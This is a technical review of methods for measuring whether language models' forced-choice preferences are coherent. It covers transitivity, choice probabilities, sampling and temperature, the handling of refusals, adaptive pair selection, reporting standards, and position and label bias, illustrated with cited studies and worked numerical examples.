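# Methods for Measuring Preference Coherence in Language Models

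## What it means for preferences to be coherent

Preference coherence is the degree to which choices fit a single consistent set of preferences. Psychologists and economists have long tested it in people, and researchers now run similar tests on large language models. Most of these tests use forced-choice questions, which require the model to pick one of two options. Researchers ask a model many such questions and check whether its answers fit together.

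In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked questions of this kind about 500 outcomes. Each prompt describes two states of the world and asks, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" In one example, option A is that OpenAI's model weights (the learned numbers that make up a language model) escape permanent deletion, and option B is that "you" save a child from terminal illness. The prompt tells the model to reply with only the letter A or B.

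A reply of B may mean that the model ranks the child's life above the weights. The same reply could also come from a model that tends to answer B whenever the options look close, or from a chance draw from a model that usually answers A. A single answer also cannot be incoherent, because there is no other answer for it to contradict. If a researcher records one answer per pair, the choices can contradict each other only when there are at least three options.

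### Completeness and transitivity

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which an agent ranks one thing against another. A preference relation records these comparisons for a fixed set of options. The notation x ≽ y means that the agent ranks x at least as high as y. If x ≽ y but not y ≽ x, the agent prefers x to y. If both hold, the agent is indifferent between them.

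Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the chooser prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if a chooser who ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, also ranks x at least as high as z. Decision theorists sometimes call preferences that satisfy both axioms "rational". Mazeika and colleagues call them "coherent" instead, because "rational" carries other connotations.

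According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), whether a forced choice can test completeness depends on what a preference is. If a preference is just a disposition to choose, and the chooser has to choose, completeness holds automatically. If a preference is a judgment behind the choice, the chooser may have no judgment about some pairs (philosophers call this incomparability), and a forced answer doesn't reveal that. Studies also use the word "completeness" differently. Mazeika and colleagues use a model's average decisiveness as a proxy for completeness, although a chooser who is indifferent between all options also satisfies the axiom. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) uses "completeness" for the probability that a model's reply is one of the offered labels, which is closer to a measure of following instructions.

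Most tests of preference coherence are tests of transitivity. The best-known violation of transitivity is the preference cycle, in which a chooser prefers each of three or more options to the next and also prefers the last to the first. Transitivity also rules out milder patterns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences gives an example with 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the cup before. A drinker who cannot taste a single grain is indifferent between any two neighboring cups, yet clearly prefers the first, unsweetened cup to the last. This violates transitivity because the drinker is not indifferent between the first and last cups, even though there is no cycle of strict preferences. A model that gives near-even answers could violate transitivity in the same way, which would be a much smaller fault than a cycle of confident choices.

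### Utility with three options

A preference relation on a finite set of options can be represented by an ordinal utility function if and only if it is complete and transitive. Such a function u assigns each option a number so that u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≽ y.

Three outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list (receiving a horse, a kayak or $10) are enough to show when a utility function can represent a set of choices. Suppose a chooser picks the horse over the kayak, the kayak over the $10, and the horse over the $10. The horse wins twice, the kayak once and the $10 never, and these counts form a utility function. If the chooser instead takes the $10 over the horse, each option wins once. A utility function would then need u(horse) > u(kayak) > u($10) > u(horse), which is impossible because no number is greater than itself. Three pairs with two possible answers each give eight patterns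 of strict choice. Six match the six ways of ranking three outcomes, and the other two are cycles, one in each direction.

Ordinal utilities show only the order of the options. For the horse, the kayak and the $10, the values 90, 3 and −4 would serve as well as 2, 1 and 0, so averages of ordinal utilities have no fixed meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory compares an even gamble between options with utilities 2 and 4 to one between options with utilities 0 and 5. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Raising the top value from 5 to 10 keeps the four options in the same order but gives the second gamble the higher average, 5 against 3. Evidence that a model's choices fit an ordinal scale therefore has no bearing on whether its choices between gambles make sense.

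The usual argument that cyclic preferences are a fault is the money pump. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) gives the example of a job candidate who prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. The candidate starts with A and pays a dean $20 for each swap to a preferred contract, first to C, then to B, then back to A. After three trades, the candidate has the original contract and is $60 poorer. Gustafsson does not find this standard version very convincing, because a candidate who knows the whole sequence in advance can turn down a trade, but defends other versions that work against agents with foresight.

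The money pump matters mostly where people let models buy and sell for them, since a model that answers a questionnaire makes no trades. Transitivity matters more directly for measurement. The philosopher Donald Davidson explained why by comparing preference to length. If "longer than" were not transitive, it would be unclear what a number of inches could mean. Likewise, when a model's choices cycle, any list of utilities a researcher reports will misdescribe at least one of those choices.

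### From sampled answers to choice probabilities

All of this assumes that the chooser gives the same answer every time it is shown a given pair, but language models often do not. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) points out that transitivity is an algebraic statement with no random variables. It therefore does not apply directly to a system whose answer to the same question can vary.

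The variation comes from the way the models write. A model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a single character. For every token in its vocabulary the network computes a raw score, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A sampling step then draws one token at random according to those probabilities. If the raw score of token A is s(A) and the temperature is T, the probability of A is

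P(A) = exp(s(A)/T) / Σ exp(s(j)/T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Temperature is a positive number that controls the spread. As it falls toward zero, the token with the highest score takes nearly all the probability, and as it grows without limit, every token in the vocabulary becomes equally likely. (Machine-learning writers call the raw scores "logits", which *The Token Not Taken* (2026) flags as a likely source of confusion, because in choice theory the term "logit" goes with the resulting probabilities.)

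Researchers therefore work with the choice probability, which is the probability that a model picks one option over another when asked in a specified way. They can estimate it by asking many times and counting the choices. If the developer exposes the model's token probabilities, they can also read it directly from those, as *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song et al., 2026) did. The definition includes the way of asking because the wording, the order of the options and the temperature can all change the probability.

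Log-odds are often easier to work with than probabilities. Suppose a model picks A over B with probability 0.8. The odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. An even split has log-odds of 0, and swapping A and B flips the sign, so the log-odds of picking B over A are about −1.39. When each answer is a single token, the softmax formula makes the log-odds equal to the difference between the two raw scores, divided by the temperature. Statistical models that assign each option a score also use score differences. The Bradley–Terry model treats the difference as the log-odds, while the Thurstonian model uses a normal curve to convert it to a probability.

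Here is what happens to the same pair, with the same raw scores, at three temperatures:

| Temperature | Log-odds of A over B | Choice probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.77 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 1.39 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

The model picks A more often than B in every row. Changing the temperature cannot change which of two single-token answers is more likely, so a test that uses only the direction of each choice should give the same result at any temperature, apart from sampling noise. A test that measures how decisive the choices are will give different results, and a researcher could move a model from "weak preference" to "strong preference" by changing only the temperature. If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, temperature also affects every step of the reasoning, and even the direction could change. Mazeika and colleagues report that the average utilities they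 fitted for two OpenAI models correlated above 0.99 across temperature settings. This suggests that the ranking is stable, but it is weaker evidence about the strength of the preferences, because stretching or shrinking the whole scale does not change a correlation.

Given choice probabilities, a researcher can test transitivity by counting x as ranked above y when the model picks x more than half the time, and then looking for cycles. Stricter conditions, called stochastic transitivity, also use the size of the probabilities. A model can fail such a test even though each label has one raw score within a prompt, and numerical scores always form a transitive order. Buchanan and Foster note that failure is possible because the test compares choices across separate prompts. The horse and the kayak appear in one prompt, the kayak and the $10 in another, and the horse and the $10 in a third, and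 the softmax doesn't tie the scores in one prompt to the scores in the next.

### Reliability, coherence and construct validity

Reliability is the degree to which a model gives the same answers when asked the same questions again. If the model samples its answers, its choice probabilities should stay the same, but a small number of draws estimates them imprecisely. With ten draws, the standard error is about 0.15 when the share of answers choosing an option is near one half (Alexander and Kling, 2026, *Validity Without Ground Truth*).

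Coherence concerns whether the answers to different questions fit together. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) measures it by the probability of an intransitive cycle, while Mazeika and colleagues also check how well a fitted utility scale predicts the model's choices. Coherence differs from reliability, which is whether the same question gets the same answer each time, and either can occur without the other. A lookup table that always returns rock over scissors, scissors over paper and paper over rock is perfectly reliable, but its choices form a cycle. A program that flips a fair coin for every pair is unreliable, but its true choice probabilities are all one half, which fits a utility function in which every option is equal.

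Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is named after, in this case preferences. A program that always picks the option that comes first alphabetically would choose "An asteroid impacts Earth causing global devastation" over "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", two more outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues. It would make the same choice every time, in either order of presentation. Because alphabetical order is complete and transitive, the program's choices would never cycle, and a utility scale would fit them without error. This coherence would not show that the program wants an asteroid impact.

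If preferences are just dispositions to choose, the program does seem to have a preference for early letters. But the researcher set out to measure preferences between states of the world, and the score does not measure those. Rewording the second outcome as "A 10% decline in global poverty" flips the program's choice without changing the state of the world.

The alphabetical program's choices can change when the outcomes are reworded. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025) counts agreement across equivalent wordings as a kind of reliability, called parallel-forms reliability, so the program is unreliable by that broader definition. But a program that always picks the more likely outcome would survive rewording, repeat its answers and never cycle, even though its scores would measure likelihood rather than preference. Alexander and Kling raise the same worry about real models. They had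 six models advise a household on whether to vote for cleaner water at various tax levels, and the two newest passed every test of economic consistency that could be scored from the data. They note that a model could pass by applying a learned rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of income discounted for distance, and their tests cannot distinguish that from actually weighing the case.

To judge whether choices show more than coherence, Lin uses a condition from the psychologist Denny Borsboom and colleagues: a measure is valid only if the attribute exists in the system and differences in the attribute cause differences in the score. The alphabetical program fails this condition because its choices depend on spelling. Lin calls statistical regularities that researchers mistake for real psychological phenomena "measurement phantoms", and a utility scale for the alphabetical program would be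 a clear example. Wasson and colleagues, who tested models on trade-offs between moral values, similarly treat transitive choices as necessary but not sufficient for saying that a model weighs those values. They also describe inferring a preference from a first-token probability as an assumption of their method.

Researchers cannot inspect the attribute directly, so they collect indirect evidence. The standard approach is to check that different measures of the same thing agree with each other, and agree more than measures of different things do. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces this approach to the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl in 1955. Alexander and Kling's data include a case where such agreement is missing. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, voted yes in all 600 draws of their first round, even at a tax of $3,000 a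 year for a household with an income of $75,000. When Alexander and Kling instead asked for the highest tax worth paying, for a household with an income of $100,000, the model's median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650. Its votes were consistent with each other but conflict with its open-ended answers. Alexander and Kling had not swapped the order of "Yes" and "No", and they acknowledge that a lean toward yes could explain the unanimous votes.

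## How a language model is asked to choose

Earlier studies of models' values often used questionnaires with rating scales. According to *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), the results shifted with the language of the prompt, the order of the questions and the answer options, and models had difficulty applying an absolute scale consistently. A forced choice needs no scale, because the model only compares two options.

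Several later studies reuse the forced-choice procedure from *Utility Engineering*, often with new options or slightly different wording.

### From two outcomes to a choice probability

Mazeika and colleagues started with 500 short descriptions of outcomes. Some are gifts ("You receive a kayak"), some are jobs ("You become a fry cook at McDonald's"), and some are public events ("The Federal Reserve raises interest rates by 2% to combat inflation"). The pool also includes "A selection of AIs are granted citizenship in Japan" and three hours spent on an infographic about the history of mathematics.

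Each question puts two of these outcomes into the same A-or-B template, which introduces them as "observations about the state of the world". The researchers collect ten answers at temperature 1, then swap the two outcomes and collect ten more, so that any bias toward option A or B should cancel out. If the model picks the kayak nine times in one order and seven times in the other, its estimated probability of choosing the kayak is 16/20, or 0.8.

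The researchers sample each answer independently, so no prompt includes the model's earlier choices. In one long conversation, the model could make its new answers consistent with its earlier ones, and a coherence score would partly measure memory.

Temperature 1, the usual default, leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged. At temperature 0, repeating a question would add almost no information, and a slight preference would look the same as a strong one.

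Twenty answers are still a small sample. If the true choice probability is 0.6 in both orders, twenty answers will show a majority for the wrong option about 13% of the time and a tie about 12% of the time. With ten answers, these figures rise to about 17% and 20%. Mazeika and colleagues found that collecting more than twenty answers had little effect on the fitted utilities, presumably because each outcome appears in many pairs and the errors partly cancel. This cancellation helps less in a test that examines pairs one by one, such as a count of cycles.

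### What the wording leaves open

The model is asked to compare two pieces of news without a description of the rest of the world, which Mazeika and colleagues list as a limitation. Their example is a model that already believes cancer has been cured and so might put little value on news of a cure. They conclude that utilities from different models are not perfectly comparable, although they saw little distortion in practice.

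The template also doesn't specify whether picking one outcome rules out the other. A model that compares a kayak with a 10% fall in global poverty could treat choosing the kayak as leaving poverty unchanged, or it could evaluate the kayak without considering poverty. Its choices can still be coherent if it uses the same interpretation every time, but if the interpretation changes with the other option, the choices could cycle even though the model ranks fully described states consistently.

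Longer descriptions leave fewer details unspecified. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 pairs of completed life stories, typically three to five paragraphs each, and asked which life it would prefer for itself. The stories cover work, family, income, and the age and cause of death. Any of these details could affect the choice, so the researchers randomly varied five of them, including income and age at death, to estimate how much each mattered. They wanted to learn about human preferences, and they prompted the model to choose as a person would.

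### Which options enter the pool

A coherence score depends on how hard the comparisons are. Suppose a chooser can only tell good news from bad, and its options are 250 disasters and 250 gifts. It always takes a gift over a disaster, and it picks at random between two gifts or two disasters. About half of all possible pairs set a gift against a disaster, so a fitted utility scale would predict about 75% of the chooser's answers, even though the chooser has no preferences among the gifts or among the disasters.

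The pool of outcomes can affect accuracy more than the choice of language model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports results from running the elicitation procedure on seven language models with four pools. It measures held-out accuracy, the share of choices not used in fitting that the fitted model predicts correctly. Averaged over the seven language models, accuracy was 98.6% for outcomes about religion and 92.1% for outcomes about policy. Averaged over the four pools, the language models ranged only from 93.4% to 95.6%. A researcher who compared one language model's religion score with another's policy score would mostly be measuring the difference between the pools.

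The pool of options can be designed to include easy comparisons. In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) worked with a panel of 23 experts to develop 48 principles for AI in teaching, then wrote three scenarios for each principle: one that follows it, one that is neutral and one that goes against it. In one scenario, an AI tutor shows examples and lets the learner find the pattern. In a contrasting one, it explains the full rule before any practice. Autenrieth intended the three versions to cover a range of preferences and to limit answers that merely sound correct.

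Many pairs also have an obvious answer, because 6,912 of the 10,296 possible pairs (67%) combine scenarios of different types. If a chooser always ranked "follows" above "neutral" above "goes against" and flipped a coin between scenarios of the same type, a utility scale would predict roughly 84% of its choices, and about 97% of its triplets would be free of cycles. Autenrieth reports 92.79% and 99.78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The model scores higher than this chooser on both measures, but a reader who compared it only with pure coin flips (about 50% and 75%) would overestimate how much evidence the scores provide about finer preferences.

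Researchers can also vary the kind of option. *AI Revealed Preferences* uses pairs of real-world tasks instead of descriptions of outcomes. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, used 50 items for each of four questions. Two of the questions concern jokes and moral dilemmas. The other two, which city has more people and which isotope has the longer half-life, have correct answers. Factual questions are useful because cycles in the answers to them cannot be a sign of unusual values.

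### Token probabilities, sampled answers and reasoning

Where a developer exposes token probabilities, reading those of "A" and "B" at the start of the reply takes one request per order instead of ten and removes the sampling error. The researcher then usually divides by the total for the two letters:

P(A chosen) = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B)).

The division can hide how rarely the model would reply with either letter. Suppose "A" has probability 0.06 and "B" has 0.02, while the other 0.92 belongs to tokens that would begin an explanation or a refusal. The formula gives 0.75, which looks like a clear preference. Sampled replies would reveal the problem, as would Buchanan and Foster's "completeness" score, which would be only 0.08 here.

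A third method is to sample a reply but limit it to one token. Song and colleagues did this because some base models, which are trained to continue text but not to act as assistants, gave unusable replies. They acknowledge that the limit may prevent reasoning. Abdel Haq and colleagues collected choices both as a single token and after the model had reasoned. They left out base models because such models may not engage consistently with a two-option question.

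With reasoning, the choice probability becomes an average over all the reasoning texts r that the model might write:

P(B chosen) = Σ P(r) × P(B | r).

If a model reasons before choosing between A and B, and 70% of the reasoning texts it might write lead firmly to B while the rest lead firmly to A, its probability of choosing B is 0.7. But the token probabilities for A and B at the end of any single text would be close to 0 or 1. A researcher therefore has to estimate the choice probability by sampling complete replies, including the reasoning, and this takes much more computation per answer.

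A model can answer immediately or after reasoning, and neither answer is its true preference. An immediate answer shows what the model picks without working through the options, while a reasoned answer is probably closer to what users get from models that reason by default. Reasoning can also change how consistent the choices are, so a consistency score from one mode can't be assumed to apply to the other. An instruction to respond with only "A" or "B" doesn't show which mode a study used, because a model may reason before its visible reply. The same prompt could get an immediate answer from one model and a reasoned answer from another.

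### Refusals and unusable replies

A forced choice only works if the model picks one of the options. Suppose a researcher asks a question 20 times and gets six answers for x, two for y and twelve refusals. If the researcher drops the refusals, the choice probability of x is 6/8, or 0.75. If each refusal counts as half a vote for each option, it is 12/20, or 0.6. Repeating the question until the model picks an option would also give about 0.75, but the refusals would disappear from the data.

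*Incoherent Values?* (2026) calculates accuracy only over parsed trials, which are those where the researchers could extract an answer from the model's reply. In its worked example, the model answers 3,780 of 4,200 parsed trials correctly, so its accuracy is 90%. If another 800 trials had produced no usable answer, the score would still be 90%, although the model would have answered only 76% of all 5,000 trials correctly.

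Chawla and colleagues include this behavior in their statistical model. They note that models often refuse to choose, especially in difficult ethical cases, and may then state that they are picking at random. Their formula assumes that a fraction α of choices are coin flips and that the rest follow a Bradley–Terry model:

P(x chosen) = α/2 + (1 − α) × P(x chosen under Bradley–Terry).

If a model picks at random in a fraction α = 0.2 of comparisons, a Bradley–Terry probability of 0.9 falls to 0.82. Modeling the random picks this way is better than dropping them, but using a single α treats them as equally common for every pair. If refusals cluster in the hardest pairs, the formula will misjudge those pairs, and dropping refusals will leave a data set with too many easy pairs. Some researchers let the model answer "equal" or "depends" instead, which changes the question.

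### Asking every pair or choosing pairs adaptively

A pool of N options contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so 500 outcomes give 124,750. At 20 answers per pair, asking about all of them would take almost 2.5 million answers from each model. Mazeika and colleagues fitted their utilities to 8,965 pairs, about 7% of the total. They chose the pairs with an adaptive algorithm, which uses the answers so far to decide what to ask next:

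1. Draw a random graph in which every outcome has exactly two partners. For 500 outcomes this gives 500 pairs. Ask about all of them.
2. Fit a Thurstonian model to the answers, with a mean utility and a variance for each outcome.
3. Look at the pairs that remain. Keep those in the lowest 10% for the gap between the two fitted means and also in the lowest 20% for the number of comparisons their outcomes have already had. If too few pairs qualify, relax both limits by a factor of 1.5.
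4. Ask about 500 of the qualifying pairs, drawn at random, and fill any empty places with other random pairs. Refit the model and go back to step 3.

The default settings repeat the last two steps 17 times. The formula 2N log₂ N sets the number of comparisons for N items. This is about twice as many as a sorting algorithm needs to rank them when every answer is correct, which allows for answers that vary.

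The algorithm favors pairs of options ranked close together because the model's choices between them are harder to predict. Once early answers have put an asteroid impact near the bottom and $500,000 near the top, comparing the two would add little. If a horse and a kayak are ranked close together, comparing them could still change the ranking. Mazeika and colleagues report higher accuracy with this method than with the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

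The method has drawbacks for other purposes. It asks different models about different pairs, because each model's answers influence which pairs it selects. It also oversamples close calls, so Mazeika and colleagues calculate accuracy on separate pairs drawn at random. Tests for cycles need answers to all three pairs in a triplet, and if 7% of pairs were chosen at random, only about one triplet in 2,700 would be complete. The algorithm probably produces more complete triplets than that because it selects close pairs more often, but those triplets would not be typical of the pool.

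In an optional last step, the researchers fill in "pseudolabels" for pairs they never asked about, wherever the fitted model is confident enough, and then refit it. Because these labels are predictions from a utility scale, counting them as choices would make the data look more coherent than the language model's answers were.

Autenrieth took the exhaustive route and asked GPT-5.1 about all 10,296 pairs of the 144 education scenarios, five times in each order. The smaller pool made this affordable:

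| | Mazeika and colleagues | Autenrieth |
|---|---|---|
| Options | 500 | 144 |
| Possible pairs | 124,750 | 10,296 |
| Pairs used | 8,965 for fitting | 10,296 |
| Answers per pair | 20 | 10 |
| Total answers per model | 179,300 for fitting | 102,960 |
| Comparisons per option | about 36 on average | 143 |

Because the model answered every pair, all 487,344 triplets are available, and other researchers can apply new tests without querying the model again. Chawla and colleagues also asked about every pair, repeating each one under four wordings and in both orders. Their pools of 50 items have only 1,225 pairs each, which made the extra conditions practical.

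The number of pairs in an exhaustive design grows roughly with the square of the number of options. Doubling Autenrieth's 144 scenarios would mean 41,328 pairs, about four times as many. For a pool of up to about 150 options, asking about every pair seems the better choice, especially if the researcher wants to study cycles. For 500 or more, adaptive selection is a sensible way to estimate a utility scale, and the researcher could use a separate random sample of complete triplets to study cycles.

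### What a report must state

Another team can only reproduce a coherence score if the report gives these details:

- The exact model version and the dates of the requests. Abdel Haq and colleagues used a dated snapshot because a model without one "may silently change between queries". Autenrieth also names a dated snapshot. Mazeika and colleagues give a date for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but list GPT-4o without one. For models with public weights, a revision ID does the same job, and Song and colleagues list one for each of their ten models.
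- The full text of the prompt, including any system prompt, and every option in the pool. Autenrieth followed the *Utility Engineering* template but asked "Which of the following states would you prefer?", without mentioning observations or implied states, so the two studies did not ask quite the same question.
- How the researchers obtained an answer: token probabilities, sampled letters or replies after reasoning. The temperature, any limit on reply length and the reasoning setting belong here too.
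- The number of answers in each order, and the rules for combining them and for handling ties.
- How many replies were refusals or unusable, ideally for each pair, and how the researchers counted them.
- Which pairs they asked about and how they chose them. An adaptive design also needs its settings, its random seed, the source of the held-out pairs and a statement on whether the fit includes pseudolabels.

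The raw answers are also worth publishing. Mazeika et al. and Song et al. both released their code, but code is of limited use once a developer has withdrawn the model. With the raw answers, another team can still recalculate the scores and check how much the scores depend on the rules for ties and refusals.

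## Effects of option order, labels and wording

A model that answers "A" may prefer the outcome listed there, or it may favor whichever option comes first or the letter A itself. Position bias is the tendency to pick an option because of its position in the prompt. Label bias is the tendency to pick an option because of the letter, number or word that marks it. Wording effects are changes in a model's answers when a researcher rephrases the question or the options without changing their meaning.

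The usual template always puts A first and B second, so swapping the two outcomes changes position and label together. A researcher can separate the two biases by also printing some prompts with B above A. Let d be the log-odds of choosing x over y without any bias, p the push toward the first slot, and l the push toward the letter A:

| Layout | Log-odds of choosing x |
|---|---|
| x first, labeled A | d + p + l |
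| x second, labeled B | d − p − l |
| x first, labeled B | d + p − l |
| x second, labeled A | d − p + l |

The first two rows average to d for any p and l, so under this model the ordinary swap is enough to remove both biases. A researcher needs all four layouts only to find out which bias is present.

Published results on label and position bias conflict. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites one study that found label bias stronger than position bias, and another that found a bias toward "A" in 43 models even when the options were in random order. Other work it cites found a bias toward the last option. It concludes that the size of these biases is well established but their direction is not. Buchanan and Foster had models choose between investments and saw no meaningful difference in their results when they replaced A and B with randomly chosen tokens.

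### A simple model of position bias

For most purposes p and l can be merged into one number, b. The log-odds of choosing x are then d + b when x comes first and d − b when it comes second.

Suppose d = 1 and b = 3. With x first, the log-odds are 4 and the model picks x with probability 0.98. With x second, the log-odds are −2 and the probability is 0.12. The average of the two probabilities is 0.55, which looks like near-indifference, even though the model would pick x with probability 0.73 without the bias.

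Averaging the probabilities keeps the direction of the preference but understates its strength. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove this under the simple model in their paper on *DIAL*, a method for correcting language models that judge other models' responses. Whenever d and b are both nonzero, the averaged probability is on the same side of one half as the unbiased probability, but closer to one half.

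In a small sample, the bias also makes it harder to tell which option the model prefers. With ten answers in each order, the case above would produce a tie about 30% of the time and a majority for the less preferred option about 5% of the time. For an unbiased chooser with the same d, those figures are 1.6% and 0.7%.

The shrinkage is also uneven, which matters for coherence scores. If x, y and z have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and b stays at 3, averaging the probabilities gives log-odds of 0.20 for x over y, 0.20 for y over z, and 0.54 for x over z. Under a Bradley–Terry model, the third number would equal the sum of the first two, which is 0.41. The averaged data therefore don't fit the model, even though the chooser's scores are perfectly coherent and its bias is constant. Cai and colleagues prove that this misfit occurs in general, though they add that it can be small.

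Averaging the log-odds instead avoids both problems, because the bias cancels:

((d + b) + (d − b)) / 2 = d.

In the example, (4 − 2)/2 = 1, which corresponds to the correct 73%. Buchanan and Foster use this correction on the raw scores of open-weight models. It recovers the true preference only if the bias shifts the log-odds by equal amounts in opposite directions. A single pair can't confirm this, because two unknowns can always be chosen to fit two measurements. Checking it requires many pairs, whose values of d should agree.

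The correction is much harder to use with sampled answers. When the true probability of choosing x is 0.98, all ten of ten sampled answers are x about 83% of the time, which makes the estimated log-odds infinite. In the example, sampling ten answers per order gives finite estimates for both orders only about 12% of the time. A common fix is to add 0.5 to each count, so that counts of 10 and 0 become 10.5 and 0.5. The estimate of d then averages about 0.46, less than half the true value.

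Token probabilities, where available, avoid this problem. If the reply is a single token, sampling at a higher temperature also helps. At temperature 2, the log-odds in the example halve to 2 and −1, and ten answers per order give finite estimates about 69% of the time. The researcher then doubles the result to recover the original scale.

### How often position decides the answer

The simplest measure of position bias is the share of answers that go to the first option. *PerSo* (2026) had 15 models compare two persuaders in random order. Twelve models picked the first persuader between 45% and 58% of the time, while the other three picked the second 60% to 65.5% of the time.

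A model can choose the first option about 50% of the time and still have a strong position bias. For example, it could always choose the first option in half of the pairs and always the second in the other half, regardless of which option was in that position. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports a milder real case from a social-bias benchmark on which the model could either answer or choose "unknown". The options were rotated through every position. Using one fixed order instead changed the overall rate of "unknown" replies by only 0.21 percentage points, but 7.8% of the questions switched between an answer and "unknown" when only the option positions changed.

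Counting the pairs on which a model picks the same slot in both orders is more informative. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, did this with the "AI–AI bias" data of Laurito and colleagues, who had asked five language models to choose between a human-written and a model-written description of the same product, paper or film. In the 27 runs that recorded positions, the share of answers going to the first option ranged from 0.109 to 0.923. The share of items on which the model picked the same slot twice ranged from 0.08 to 0.84, with a median of 0.40.

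With only one answer per order, some of those repeats may be due to chance, because a model choosing between the two slots at random with equal probability would pick the same slot twice half the time. But chance cannot explain first-choice rates as extreme as 0.109 and 0.923.

Position bias can also create differences that look like preferences when it is stronger for some items than for others. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B chose model-written product descriptions over human ones 19.5 percentage points less often when it had written them itself. But position determined its choice on 72% of those items, compared with 26% for descriptions by other models, which pulled the results for its own descriptions much closer to an even split. Among items where it chose the same text in both orders, it favored model-written descriptions 1.9 points more often when they were its own. Żatuchin also found that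 GPT-3.5 picked the first option 11% of the time in one run and 49% in another run of the same comparison on the same day, so a bias estimate from one run can't safely be used to correct another.

Position matters most when the options are close in value. Buchanan and Foster gave seven open-weight models three kinds of investment pairs and counted how often each model picked the same slot in both orders:

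| Type of pair | Average size of the corrected log-odds | Decided by position |
|---|---|---|
| One investment has a higher return and less risk | 6.1 | 0% |
| Higher return comes with higher risk | 4.2 | 14% |
| Equal in value according to the fitted utility | 1.8 | 42% |

A model will look almost free of position bias if the pool has many pairs in which it strongly prefers one option. Adaptive sampling selects close pairs, so it will make the same model look more biased.

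Asking models to reason before answering did not remove the bias. Buchanan and Foster tried this with four of the models, and the bias toward the first option grew in three and reversed in the fourth. For two investments of equal value, their estimates imply that Llama 3.1 8B would pick the first 54% of the time without reasoning and 93% of the time with it. More decisive answers overall could explain some of this growth, but they can't explain all of it, because in Google's Gemma 2 the bias roughly tripled while the effect of the investments' value on the answer rose by only 4%.

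### Does "always pick A" express indifference?

Mazeika and colleagues argue that order effects are not evidence against a model having preferences. A model that is indifferent between two options but cannot answer "equal" might always give the same reply, such as "A". Averaging its replies over both orders gives an even split, which correctly represents indifference.

They offer two main pieces of evidence. Across a wide range of models, utilities fitted to answers averaged over both orders predict held-out choices markedly better than utilities fitted without averaging. They also show how GPT-4o chose between a car and three sums of money:

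| Sum offered | Money listed as A | Car listed as A |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | B (car) | A (car) |
| $3,000 | A (money) | A (car) |
| $10,000 | A (money) | B (money) |

GPT-4o's answers clearly depend on the amount of money, so it does not simply pick "A" every time. It is less clear whether it is indifferent between the car and $3,000. In the simple model, "A" is the more likely answer in both orders whenever b is greater than |d|. With b = 3, GPT-4o could moderately prefer the car or the money and still mostly answer "A" in both orders.

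The better held-out fit also doesn't show whether position only broke ties or overrode real but weak preferences, because averaging would improve the fit in both cases.

Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, set out to distinguish these two cases. They compare answers at temperature 0 with answers at temperature 1, using both orders equally often:

- A preference is robust if the model picks the same option in both orders at temperature 0 and also picks it more than half the time at temperature 1.
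- It is fragile if position decides at temperature 0, but one option wins more than half the time at temperature 1.
- The model is indifferent if position decides at temperature 0 and the options split evenly at temperature 1.

In their worked example, option a has a utility of 5, option b has a utility of 5.1, and whichever comes first gains 0.2. At temperature 0 the first option always wins, so the model picks the worse option half the time. They represent temperature 1 by adding random noise between −0.4 and 0.4. Option b then wins 87.5% of the time when it comes first and 37.5% when it comes second, or 62.5% overall, which reveals the preference for b.

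Yin and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B to choose wall colors for a child's room. Each model saw one pair of colors at each of four quality levels, for twelve pairs in total. At temperature 0, the models picked the same position at least 98% of the time for every pair. At temperature 1, they had a statistically significant preference for one color in eight of the twelve pairs. The other color is "inferior" only in the sense that the model chose it less often, since there is no correct color. Results were similar for résumés, including one case where a model picked one résumé 1.5 times as often as the other.

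These results show that position can override a preference, but not how often it does. Yin and colleagues deliberately chose pairs in which neither color won consistently, so the twelve-out-of-twelve result can't be used to estimate how often position decides the answer. The four remaining cases may also include preferences too weak to detect. With the 50 answers per order that Yin and colleagues collected, a binomial test on the pooled answers would detect the preference in the d = 1, b = 3 example only about 2% of the time.

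Several further observations would help to separate indifference from an overridden preference:

- The lean that remains after correcting for order. An indifferent model should show none, while a model with a hidden preference should lean the same way in every rerun. The lean should also agree with what the model's other choices imply about the two options.
- The improvement needed to end the "always A" pattern. If GPT-4o were exactly indifferent between a car and $3,000, an extra $100 should be enough. If a bias is hiding a preference, the extra money may have to be much larger. The amounts in the car example are too far apart to tell, and a wide range of "always A" answers could also indicate incomparability.
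- The size of the bias in clear-cut pairs. If "A" stands for indifference, swapping the options should shift the log-odds only when the options are close. A constant bias would shift them equally everywhere, although it would change the answer only in close pairs.
- The reply when "no preference" is available. An indifferent model should choose it for the pairs that position used to decide, and rarely for the others.

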